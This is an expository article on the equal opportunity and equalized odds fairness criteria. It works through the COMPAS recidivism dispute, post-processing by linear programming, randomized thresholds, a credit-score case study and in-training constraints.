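# Equal opportunity constraints in supervised learning and their use in public decisions

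## Error rates, base rates and the two criteria

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are two conditions on a predictor's mistakes. In supervised learning, a computer fits a rule to past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and the user applies the rule to new people whose outcomes are not yet known. Any such rule is wrong about some people, and it may be wrong more often about one racial group or one sex than another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed that a predictor should err at the same rate in every such group, and showed how to adjust a trained predictor until it does. Equalized odds applies this requirement to both kinds of mistake that a yes-or-no prediction can make, while equal opportunity applies it only to mistakes about people who merit the favourable decision.

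The best-known dispute over such error rates had begun a few months earlier, in May 2016. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that software used across the United States to predict future crime was biased against Black people. The software, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), came from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of a new offence from 1 to 10, and Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

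*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica obtained two years of Broward scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's guide gave for the score. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more, Northpointe's "medium" and "high" bands, as a prediction of rearrest. Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 (44.9 per cent) had such a score, compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest (23.5 per cent). Among defendants who did have a new arrest, 47.7 per cent of white defendants had scored low, compared with 28.0 per cent of Black defendants.

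According to Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Northpointe replied that among defendants with high scores, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own tables support this, with 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white. Other critics, Flores and colleagues, found that Black and white defendants with the same score had roughly the same chance of rearrest. Chouldechova confirmed both findings on the same data, but also confirmed that the error rates were unequal at every cutoff on the scale, which answers the complaint that the journalists had counted too low a score, 5, as a warning.

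Neither side made an arithmetic error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that the two sides measured different things. Scholars still argue about details. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) records objections to the base rate used in the analysis, and *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces an inflated rearrest rate to a mistake in building the data set, which had little effect on the two error rates.

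### The same mistakes over two denominators

Stating the disagreement exactly requires some notation. A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose error rates are compared. Y is the label, the recorded outcome on which developers train and test the predictor. For COMPAS, Y = 1 means a new arrest within two years, which is only a stand-in for offending. R is the score, which is higher when Y = 1 looks more likely. A decision-maker usually turns R into a yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ, by choosing a threshold t and setting Ŷ = 1 whenever R exceeds t. When the predicted outcome is rearrest, Ŷ = 1 means the person is flagged. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. In the Broward data it was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

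In an invented example with round numbers, two groups have 1,000 people each, and the label is a new arrest, as in Broward County.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 350 | 168 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 150 | 132 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 150 | 72 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 350 | 628 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 56% |
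| False positive rate | 30% | 10.3% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 70% | 70% |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the predictor flags, which is 350 of 500 in group 1 and 168 of 300 in group 2. The false negative rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom it does not flag, 30 per cent in group 1 and 44 per cent in group 2. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it flags, 150 of 500 in group 1 and 72 of 700 in group 2. Each of these rates is calculated among people with the same later outcome, whereas predictive parity concerns people with the same prediction. It holds when the same share of flagged people has Y = 1 in every group. It holds here because 350 of the 500 people flagged in group 1 and 168 of the 240 flagged in group 2 have Y = 1, which is 70 per cent in both groups.

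Both calculations count the same false positives. In group 2, these 72 people are 30 per cent of the 240 with a flag, the same share as in group 1, but they are also 72 of the 700 with no new arrest, which is about a third of group 1's rate. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that a higher base rate raises the false positive rate because it puts more people over the threshold, which adds false positives, and leaves fewer people without a new arrest to divide them by. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) compares predictive parity to the proportion of people in jail who are innocent, and the false positive rate to the proportion of innocent people who are in jail. An innocent defendant might reasonably care about the second figure, and a judge deciding a flagged case about the first.

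Calibration within groups is the condition that Flores and colleagues tested. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of Y = 1 whatever their group:

Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = Pr(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2), for every score r.

A calibrated score can violate predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out, because predictive parity pools everyone above the threshold. Suppose that in both groups 50 per cent of people who score 6 and 80 per cent of those who score 9 have a new arrest, so the score is calibrated. If one group's flagged members are 300 people who score 6 and 100 who score 9, 57.5 per cent of them will have a new arrest. If the other group's are 100 who score 6 and 300 who score 9, the figure is 72.5 per cent. A flag can also meet predictive parity without being calibrated. In invented groups 1 and 2, the flag meets predictive parity, but 30 per cent of the unflagged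 people in group 1 have a new arrest, compared with only 17.4 per cent in group 2.

Holding error rates equal across groups can also make predictive parity fail. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) show this in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* with an imaginary parole board. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole and 500 succeed, and the predictor is wrong for 40 per cent of each group. Among the men, 1,000 fail and 500 succeed, with the same error rates. A prediction of failure is then wrong for 40 per cent of the women who receive one but 25 per cent of the men, while a prediction of success is wrong for 40 per cent of the women and 57 per cent of the men. Outside special cases such as perfect prediction, it is mathematically impossible for groups with different base rates to have both equal error rates and predictive parity.

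### From blindness and equal shares to equal error rates

The simplest proposal for a fair predictor is to withhold the protected attribute from it. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it because other features, such as the languages a family speaks at home, can reveal the attribute. Such features are called redundant encodings. Even where no feature acts as a proxy, withholding the attribute does not equalize error rates, since a difference in base rates is enough to make them differ. Long notes that COMPAS does not take race as an input.

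Demographic parity looks at the decisions alone. It requires that the predictor mark the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2).

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity, both of which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and more or less at random among applicants from the other, as long as the percentages selected matched. This can happen without malice when the training data contain few people from the second group. Second, if repayment rates differ between groups, a perfectly accurate predictor would select different shares of each, so demographic parity would rule it out. In their case study of American credit scores, a lender kept 69.8 per cent of the greatest possible profit under demographic parity and 92.8 per cent under equal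 opportunity.

The argument about carelessness seems to show decisively that demographic parity is not a sufficient test. The strength of the argument about perfection depends on the quality of the label, because a predictor that reproduces Y perfectly also reproduces whatever is wrong with Y. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* accordingly recommends demographic parity where there is no agreed ground truth and the records are expected to be prejudiced. Chouldechova finds it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

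What Hardt and colleagues put in its place is a condition that lets decisions differ between groups only as far as outcomes do. A predictor satisfies equalized odds when Ŷ and A are independent given Y. With yes-or-no predictions and two groups, that comes to

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

The line for y = 1 makes the true positive rates equal, and the line for y = 0 makes the false positive rates equal. Equal opportunity keeps only one of the two:

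Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = 1).

A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. A score R satisfies equalized odds if it is independent of A given Y, and decisions made by applying any threshold to R then satisfy it as well. The predictor in the invented example satisfies neither criterion, because its true positive rates differ between the groups (70 and 56 per cent), as do its false positive rates (30 and 10.3 per cent).

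Equalized odds has a consequence for the shares that demographic parity compares. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, derives it in a few lines. The share of a group that receives a flag is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the rest of the group times the false positive rate. If both rates are the same in the two groups, subtracting one share from the other leaves

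gap in flags = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × gap in base rates.

For a predictor that beats guessing but is not perfect, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate lies between 0 and 1. If both invented groups have a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 30 per cent, the predictor flags 50 per cent of group 1 and 42 per cent of group 2. That gap is 8 points, while the recorded outcomes differ by 20. An agency that adopts equalized odds therefore makes decisions that differ less between groups than the recorded outcomes do, and the difference shrinks as the predictor becomes less accurate. McNamara notes that people disagree about whether this is a correction or a distortion, largely according to how far they trust the records.

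Both criteria can be checked using only counts of labels, predictions and group membership, so ProPublica could test a commercial product without seeing its formula. For the same reason, they give little information about how a gap arose. Hardt and colleagues stated that meeting or violating their condition does not prove a predictor fair or unfair, and they offered the measure as a way to find issues that deserve a closer look.

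### Which error rate equal opportunity equalizes

Accounts of equal opportunity disagree about which rate it concerns, some giving the true positive rate and some the false positive rate. The trouble lies in the coding of Y. When Hardt and colleagues define the criterion they take Y = 1 to be the "advantaged" outcome: not defaulting on a loan, admission to a college, a promotion. Ŷ = 1 is then the decision that people want, and equal opportunity means that those who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. That is an equal true positive rate. (Their paper adds to the muddle, since its introduction gives "default on loan" as an example of Y.)

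Risk scores in criminal justice use the opposite coding. Y = 1 means a new arrest, Ŷ = 1 may mean detention, and the people who merit the favourable decision have Y = 0. Applying equal opportunity here requires swapping the codes, so that Y = 1 means no new arrest and Ŷ = 1 means release. The true positive rate is then the share released among people who would not be rearrested, which equals one minus the false positive rate under the original coding. Equal opportunity in detention therefore requires equal false positive rates under the original coding, which is how McNamara reads it. Equalized odds is the same under either coding because it constrains both the true and false positive rates.

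Some models, however, flag people for help rather than detention. For *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office on a model to identify people likely to return with a new misdemeanour case or jail booking, so that staff could prepare social service plans for them in advance. A plan takes effect only if the person does return. A false positive therefore wastes staff time but does the person little harm, while a false negative leaves someone without help that might have broken the cycle of repeated cases and bookings. They compared recall across racial and ethnic groups, a criterion they identified with the equality of opportunity in Hardt, Price and Srebro's paper.

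| Decision | Y = 1 means | Ŷ = 1 brings | Who merits the favourable decision | Rate to equalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Repayment | A loan | People who would repay | True positive rate |
| Pretrial detention | New arrest | Detention | People with no new arrest | False positive rate |
| Support programme | New case or booking | Help | People with a new case or booking | True positive rate |

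Some decisions can do harm through either kind of error, as when a doctor performs a risky operation on a healthy patient or withholds it from a sick one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* gives risky treatment as a case for equalized odds.

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which describes an auditing toolkit for data scientists and policymakers, recommends comparing false positives when an intervention could hurt people and false negatives when it mostly helps them. This rule is sound, but it doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute, because the paper lists two measures for harmful interventions, the false positive rate and the share of flagged people who are false positives. ProPublica used the first, and Northpointe's predictive parity requires the second to be equal across groups. Someone still has to choose whether to divide the number of false positives by the number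 of people who did not reoffend or by the number who were flagged.

Which group is worse off also depends on what the flag is used for. If flagged people are detained in the invented example, group 1 is worse off, because 30 per cent of its members with no new arrest would be locked up, against 10.3 per cent in group 2. If they are instead given a place on a support programme, group 2 is worse off, even with the same scores and outcomes, because the programme misses 44 per cent of the people in group 2 who will have a new arrest, against 30 per cent in group 1.

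Equalizing either rate would require a higher threshold for group 1 than for group 2, whether the flag means jail or help. The higher threshold would spare some people in group 1 from jail, but it would also deny some of them help. Long makes a similar point with an imaginary scheme that pays cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require a higher bar for Black defendants to get the money. Switching to the true positive rate, the appropriate one for a benefit, would not reverse the direction, because COMPAS flagged 72 per cent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 52 per cent of the white ones. Rodolfa and colleagues found a similar effect on paper in Los Angeles. When they equalized recall within a fixed list of 150 people, the list included many more Hispanic people, a group the unadjusted model had under-represented, and fewer Black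 people.

Which errors are harmful depends on what officials do with a flag. After long discussion with the City Attorney's staff, Rodolfa and colleagues assumed that attention from the office would benefit the people on the list, and they wrote that the office should keep testing this assumption. If a prosecutor used the same list to seek longer sentences, the false positives would be the harmful errors, and equal recall would not protect people from them.

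## Adjusting a finished predictor

Once an agency has chosen which error rates to equalize, it can do so without rebuilding its model. Hardt and colleagues change some of a trained predictor's outputs, using only each person's original prediction and group, a technique called post-processing. Like checking the two criteria, it requires only counts of past cases, such as the eight counts in the invented example of two groups of 1,000 people. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for imposing conditions on error rates, which researchers often apply before they consider other aims.

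### From eight counts to four probabilities

Each group can be plotted as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the example, group 1 lies at (30, 70) and group 2 at (10.3, 56), in per cent. A predictor satisfies equalized odds when the two points coincide.

The agency can move a group's point by randomly changing the predictor's output. If it cancels every flag in group 1, the point moves to (0, 0), and if it flags everyone, the point moves to (100, 100). Reversing every prediction gives (70, 30). Cancelling each flag with a probability of one half gives (15, 35), halfway between the original point and (0, 0). By varying the probabilities, the agency can reach every point in the four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (30, 70), (100, 100) and (70, 30), and no others. The figure for group 2 has corners at (0, 0),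 (10.3, 56), (100, 100) and (89.7, 44). The agency can move both groups to any point that lies in both figures, so the overlap contains every equalized-odds predictor it can make from the original flags.

To choose a point in the overlap, the agency must decide what each kind of error costs. Suppose a false positive and a false negative cost the same, so that the aim is simply the fewest errors. Let k₁ be the probability that a flagged person in group 1 keeps the flag, and n₁ the probability that an unflagged person in group 1 gets a new one, with k₂ and n₂ for group 2. The expected number of errors among the 2,000 people is

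800 − 200k₁ + 200n₁ − 96k₂ + 496n₂.

The coefficient of k₁ is −200 because 350 of the flagged people in group 1 have a new arrest and 150 do not, so keeping all their flags prevents 350 errors and causes 150. The agency looks for probabilities that make this sum as small as possible while satisfying two equations:

0.30k₁ + 0.70n₁ = 0.103k₂ + 0.897n₂ (equal false positive rates)

0.70k₁ + 0.30n₁ = 0.56k₂ + 0.44n₂ (equal true positive rates)

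The four unknowns appear only in plain sums, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, write out the general version and note that it can have more than one best solution.

Here the solution is k₁ = 0.922, n₁ = 0, k₂ = 1 and n₂ = 0.194, which gives both groups a false positive rate of 27.6 per cent and a true positive rate of 64.5 per cent. When the predictor is in use, the software makes a random draw for each flagged person in group 1 and each unflagged person in group 2, cancelling about 8 per cent of the flags in group 1 (39 people) and flagging about 19 per cent of the unflagged people in group 2 (147 people).

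The table compares this with the original flags and with a rule that equalizes only the false positive rate, as equal opportunity requires if a flag leads to detention.

| Rule | Group | False positive rate | True positive rate | False positives | All errors | Share of flagged people with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 1 | 30% | 70% | 150 | 300 | 70% |
| Original flags | 2 | 10.3% | 56% | 72 | 204 | 70% |
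| Equalized odds | 1 | 27.6% | 64.5% | 138 | 316 | 70% |
| Equalized odds | 2 | 27.6% | 64.5% | 194 | 300 | 50% |
| Equal false positive rates only | 1 | 30% | 70% | 150 | 300 | 70% |
| Equal false positive rates only | 2 | 30% | 65.7% | 210 | 313 | 48% |

Both adjustments equalize the rates they are designed to equalize, but it is much less clear whether they make the decisions fairer. Under equalized odds, errors rise from 504 to 616, almost entirely because false positives rise from 222 to 332. If everyone flagged is jailed, 110 more people with no new arrest go to jail. False positives fall by 12 in group 1, whose members had the complaint, and rise by 122 in group 2.

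*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls this levelling down. A method levels down when it reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The rule that equalizes only false positive rates is a pure case, because it leaves every prediction in group 1 unchanged and flags 22 per cent of the unflagged people in group 2 at random.

That outcome depends heavily on weighting both errors equally. If a false positive is given even 10 per cent more weight than a false negative, the best way to equalize false positive rates is to cancel about two-thirds of group 1's flags and leave group 2 alone, which results in 123 false positives instead of 360. Under equalized odds, once a false positive has more than about 1.6 times the weight of a false negative, the best solution is to flag nobody, although the original flags would still be worth acting on at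 twice the weight. The criterion does not specify these weights, so an agency that sets them carelessly may jail more people in group 2 when it could have jailed fewer in group 1.

The method also requires each person's group, both when the agency calculates the probabilities and when it applies them. Awasthi and colleagues proved that even if the group records used in the calculation contain mistakes, post-processing cannot widen the gap in either error rate as long as two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes about group must be unrelated to the original prediction. Second, for each outcome, the misclassified shares of the two groups must add up to no more than 100 per cent. Their paper also gives examples in which a moderate breach of the first condition, or a very small breach of the second, left the adjusted predictor more unequal than the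 original.

### Thresholds on a score

A yes-or-no flag doesn't show which of the unflagged people came closest to being flagged, so the linear program can only pick among them at random. Because a score ranks them, Hardt and colleagues recommend working from the score where there is one.

Each threshold on a score produces one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Plotting this pair for every threshold gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that it flags nobody, to (100, 100), where it flags everyone. Each group has its own curve, and the higher the curve, the better the score separates the group's members with Y = 1 from those with Y = 0.

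A fixed threshold puts a group at one point on its own ROC curve. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so fixed thresholds can satisfy it only where the curves meet. The curves may meet only at their two ends, and if they do cross elsewhere, the decision-maker may not want the error rates at that point.

Randomizing the threshold gets around this. Suppose that in the group with the higher curve, a strict threshold gives (10, 45) and a lenient one gives (30, 75). If the software picks between them by a fair coin toss for each person, the group ends up at (20, 60). The software always flags people above the strict threshold, never flags people below the lenient one, and flags people in between half the time. A fixed threshold between the two might have given (20, 64), so the coin toss makes the predictor worse for this group. This is intentional, because it brings the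 group down to the other group's curve.

At any given false positive rate, equalized odds therefore allows a true positive rate no higher than that of the group with the lowest ROC curve. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, observe that adjusting a yes-or-no predictor often gives a result even worse than the weakest group's original performance.

Equal opportunity is easier to meet. A lender that wants to approve 80 per cent of the people who would repay, in every group, draws a horizontal line at 80 and reads off the threshold where each group's curve crosses it. One fixed threshold per group is enough, so the lender doesn't have to randomize any decisions. It then tries lines at different heights to find the most profitable one. For detention, where the rate to equalize is the false positive rate, the line is vertical and the procedure is otherwise the same.

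Hardt and colleagues assume here that the curves are continuous. COMPAS has only ten scores, so each group's curve is a few separate points, and two groups' points will seldom match exactly. An agency with such a score has to accept a small gap between the groups or decide at random for the people at one score. A yes-or-no flag gives each group only one point besides the curve's two ends, which is why the equal-opportunity rule in the table had to flag people at random.

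### How close the result is to the best possible

Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting a finished predictor can work as well as designing one for fairness from the start, provided the decision-maker has the Bayes optimal score. This score equals each person's true probability of Y = 1 given everything the data record about that person, including the group. No predictor satisfying equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one that post-processing this score can produce. The same is true of equal opportunity, and of any other condition that depends only on labels, predictions and group membership.

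The proof starts with any rule that uses all of a person's features and satisfies the condition. A new rule applies the original one to the features of someone drawn at random from the same group with the same score. Since the score is the true probability, the features add no information about the outcome, so the new rule has the same error rates and loss as the original. The new rule needs only the person's score and group, so it is a case of post-processing.

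Real scores are only estimates of that probability. For these, Hardt and colleagues give a bound:

expected loss after adjustment ≤ lowest possible expected loss + 2√2 · d(R, R*)

R is the score in use, R* is the optimal score, and "lowest possible" means lowest among predictors that meet the condition. The distance d, called the conditional Kolmogorov distance, measures how differently the two scores are distributed. It is the largest difference, across all thresholds and all combinations of group and outcome, between the share of people above the threshold under R and the share under R*.

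The bound confirms that improving the score improves the adjusted predictor, but it is loose. If the two scores never differ by more than 5 percentage points in this sense, and each error counts as a loss of 1, the bound allows the adjusted predictor to make 14 more errors per 100 people than the best fair one. For comparison, the original predictor in the invented example makes 25 errors per 100. An agency also cannot calculate d, because nobody observes the true probabilities.

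The optimality result also does not cover yes-or-no predictors, which discard most of the information in a score. Tang and Zhang proved that building equalized odds into training never does worse than adjusting a yes-or-no predictor afterwards, and can do better. Hardt and colleagues do not claim that the adjusted predictor will be good in absolute terms. They advise collecting more data and better features first, and adjusting the predictor afterwards only when that is no longer possible.

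### Decisions by coin toss

Randomness is hard to avoid under equalized odds. Tang and Zhang showed that a predictor without it can satisfy equalized odds only if, among people with the same outcome, the combinations of features that the rule flags are equally common in every group. They regard this as very restrictive, since choosing a rule for accuracy does not ensure that it meets this condition. They also showed that, with randomness allowed, any predictor better than guessing can be turned into one that satisfies equalized odds and is still better than guessing. When they compared several methods on real data, the 2016 method came closest to equalized odds but did not have the lowest error.

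Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call the method wasteful because the decision-maker deliberately ignores information it has about a person. They add that the people whose decisions are randomized are not necessarily the uncertain cases, just the unlucky ones, and that if the method only degrades predictions for the better-served group, no group has reason to prefer it. The last point applies exactly to the equal-false-positive rule in the table. Under equalized odds, group 1 gains a little.

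People in different groups also face different odds. In the example, an unflagged person has a 19 per cent chance of a random flag in group 2 but no chance in group 1. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) treats this as a separate kind of unfairness, which can exist even when the group rates match. In its loan example, the method may give members of one group odds of approval that members of another cannot get.

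*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) notes that a randomized rule can treat the same person differently on a second assessment. Tang and Zhang worry that people could exploit this deliberately, for example by rerunning the model until it approves them. An applicant with a 19 per cent chance per attempt would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten attempts. An agency could prevent this by randomizing once per applicant and recording the result, but the other objections would remain.

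Courts are especially averse to deciding cases by chance. In *Randomization in Adjudication*, Samaha (2009) describes a New York judge who tossed a coin to decide between 20 and 30 days in jail. The state's judicial conduct commission barred the judge from office. Michigan's high court censured a family judge, who also faced an unrelated charge, for using a coin to decide where two children would spend Christmas Eve, even though she had found the two sides' arguments equally strong. Yet courts routinely assign cases to judges by lottery, and Samaha argues that this makes some outcomes random too, because judges differ. He considers lotteries most defensible when people have equally strong claims to something that cannot be divided, when any other rule would encourage destructive behaviour, or when officials will learn something from the results.

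By that standard, a coin toss for the last places on a support programme seems acceptable among people with nearly the same score. Using one to decide detention is harder to defend. The case for detaining the 147 people flagged at random in the example is weaker than for those originally flagged, because 17 per cent of them will have a new arrest, compared with 70 per cent of the original group. A judge also cannot tell the two kinds of flag apart, so a random flag looks like evidence about the defendant, which a coin toss in open court would not.

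Some of the randomness can be reduced. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues chose, among the many pairs of thresholds that satisfy equalized odds, the ones with the fewest people in between. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) extends the linear program to predictions with more than two possible values and lets the user tolerate a small gap between groups. Another option, from *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), is to use the most probable prediction instead of drawing one at random, which loses some accuracy or mildly violates the condition. In the invented example this would undo the whole adjustment, because no prediction has more than a 19 per cent chance of changing.

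Noriega-Campero and colleagues propose collecting more facts about the members of a group that the model predicts badly, or about any individual whose case is still uncertain, until the prediction is confident enough. They tested this on four public data sets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households in which the task was to identify the poor. On that survey and a set of American income records, they compared their method with randomization, requiring both equal opportunity and calibration. For the same average number of facts per person, their method gave both groups substantially lower error rates.

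This approach suits a hospital, which orders further tests when a diagnosis is in doubt. It is less useful to an agency that already has all the information it will get. Such an agency could equalize error rates only by ignoring some of what it knows about one group, which wastes information just as a coin flip does. Asking more questions may also reduce the privacy of the people who must answer them, a problem that Noriega-Campero and colleagues leave for future work.

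### The credit score study

Hardt and colleagues compared equal opportunity with demographic parity in a case study of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850. The label was default, defined as failing to pay some debt for at least 90 days within the following 18 to 24 months. The four groups were Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers do not default, which is the rate at a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loans. For this lender, a default costs about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under several rules and compared the profits with those of a lender free to set whatever threshold earns the most from each group.

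| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Race blind (one threshold for everyone) | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Under both the race-blind threshold and the profit-maximizing thresholds, Black people who would have repaid a loan were much less likely to qualify for one than white or Asian people who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed the pattern. Equal opportunity removed it and reduced profit by 7.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

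Equalized odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity because the score was most accurate for white people, the majority. Under equal opportunity the lender can still use that accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default, but under equalized odds it cannot turn them away at a higher rate than defaulters in other groups. It therefore has to predict default in every group as inaccurately as in the group where prediction is hardest. It also becomes more cautious, so people in every group who would repay find it slightly harder to get a loan. This is levelling down on real data, although Hardt and colleagues do not use the term.

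The percentages are best read as an illustration, because they come from the distribution of scores and defaults in each group, not from any lender's records. The label counts default on any account, which was far more common at the 620 cutoff (18 per cent) than default on a particular new loan (about 2 per cent). Hardt and colleagues chose this label partly because it made the difference between their two criteria easier to see. Borrowers can also go to more than one lender. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025) find that when several firms each adopt a fair predictor, equal opportunity at every firm does not guarantee equal opportunity in the market.

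### Who pays for the errors

Hardt and colleagues see the lost profit as an advantage. A lender that only maximizes profit may find that a small group is not worth the effort of predicting well. It then refuses most of the group's members, including many who would repay, so the borrowers suffer for the lender's poor predictions. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve as large a share of the people who would repay in that group as in any other. Because it cannot tell them apart from those who would default, it approves more of the latter too. The lender then loses money on its poor predictions, and unlike the borrowers, it can improve them by collecting better data. Equalized odds strengthens this incentive, since one badly predicted group, however small, makes the predictions worse for everybody.

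*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a firm whose data understate one group's qualifications. Without a fairness condition, these errors affect only decisions about that group, and if the group is small the firm has little reason to correct them. A fairness condition links the groups' thresholds, so bad data about the small group also distort decisions about the large one, and the firm has more to gain from correcting the data.

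Fu, Aseri and colleagues reach the opposite result in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*. Their model compares a firm that must satisfy equal opportunity with a firm that must use one threshold for everyone. Each firm decides how much to spend on accuracy, which improves predictions more for the regular group than for the protected one. The firm under equal opportunity must reject some of the safer candidates that a better model would find and accept some riskier ones, so it earns less from each improvement and spends less on accuracy. Because its model is then less accurate, it becomes more cautious and raises its thresholds. In a risky market, this can leave even the protected group with fewer approvals than under a single threshold.

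The disagreement is about what drives investment. Hardt and colleagues look at how much a lender loses through poor prediction. Fu and colleagues look at how much it would gain from predicting a little better, which is what a profit-seeking firm would weigh. But their firm chooses only an overall level of spending, so it cannot respond as Hardt and colleagues hoped, by directing money to the group that the model serves badly. All of these arguments are theoretical, and none is based on evidence of how lenders have responded to such a rule.

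Both sides assume a decision-maker that loses money when it makes a mistake, which does not describe a court deciding whom to detain before trial. In the invented example, moving to equalized odds adds 110 false positives and only about 2 false negatives. The public blames a court for false negatives, when someone it released is arrested again. The added false positives are people held in jail who would not have been arrested again, and they bear the harm of the adjustment instead of the court.

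Detention costs public money, and there is good evidence that officials take that cost into account when their own government pays it. Ouss (2020), in *Misaligned incentives and the scale of incarceration in the United States*, studied a 1996 Californian law that made counties pay more of the cost of keeping young offenders in state facilities. Counties had been paying 25 dollars a month per offender, while county officials largely decided who went. The law raised the basic charge to 150 dollars, with a sliding scale according to the offence. The number of young people the counties sent to state facilities fell by 40 to 60 per cent, with no rise in juvenile arrests.

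This probably doesn't rescue the incentive argument for courts. American counties or cities usually pay for local jails, so the cost of pretrial detention already tends to fall on a government close to the court that orders it. But a night in jail costs the same whether or not the prisoner would have committed an offence if released. A higher bill gives officials a reason to detain fewer people, which is what Ouss found, but no particular reason to predict better. Many courts also buy their risk tools from a company, as Broward County did, and have no model of their own to improve. To recreate the lender's incentive, someone would have to charge the court only for its false positives. Nobody can count these among people in jail, because detainees had little chance to show that they would not have offended.

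## Building the constraint into training

Instead of post-processing a finished model, a developer who still controls the training can limit the gaps in error rates at that stage, with an in-training constraint. Training is a search for the parameters θ, the numbers inside the model, that give the lowest prediction loss on past cases. To aim for equalized odds, the developer restricts the search:

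minimize loss(θ)

subject to |FPR₁(θ) − FPR₂(θ)| ≤ ε and |TPR₁(θ) − TPR₂(θ)| ≤ ε.

FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates of groups 1 and 2, and ε is the tolerance, the largest gap the developer will accept. Equal opportunity requires only one of the two limits. A tolerance can also be a ratio. An example in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) caps each group's false negative rate at 110 per cent of the overall rate.

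A tolerance of zero rarely works on real records. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, give an example in which one group has two people with Y = 1 and the other has three. The true positive rate can be 0, 50 or 100 per cent in the smaller group and 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent in the larger. Without randomness, the rates match only if the model flags all five people or none. Larger samples narrow the gaps between possible rates, but a perfect match in the training data still does not guarantee a match among new people.

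### Why error rates are hard to constrain

Most training methods calculate how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then move the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work for an error rate, because the rate is based on a count. A slight change in θ shifts everyone's score a little, but the rate stays the same until somebody's score crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. The rate is therefore flat almost everywhere, and its slope doesn't show which way to move the parameters.

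Ordinary training has the same difficulty when it tries to minimize the number of mistakes. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (2020) notes that doing this directly is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The usual remedy is to minimize a substitute such as the hinge loss, which is zero for a clearly correct prediction and rises in a straight line as the score moves toward the wrong side. For a simple model the hinge loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom.

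A gap between groups is harder to replace with a bowl-shaped function because it has to stay between −ε and ε. The parameters that keep such a function below an upper limit form one solid region, which is easy to search, but those that keep it above a lower limit form a region with a hole in the middle. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018), which deals with demographic parity, avoids this problem by using a different substitute function for each limit.

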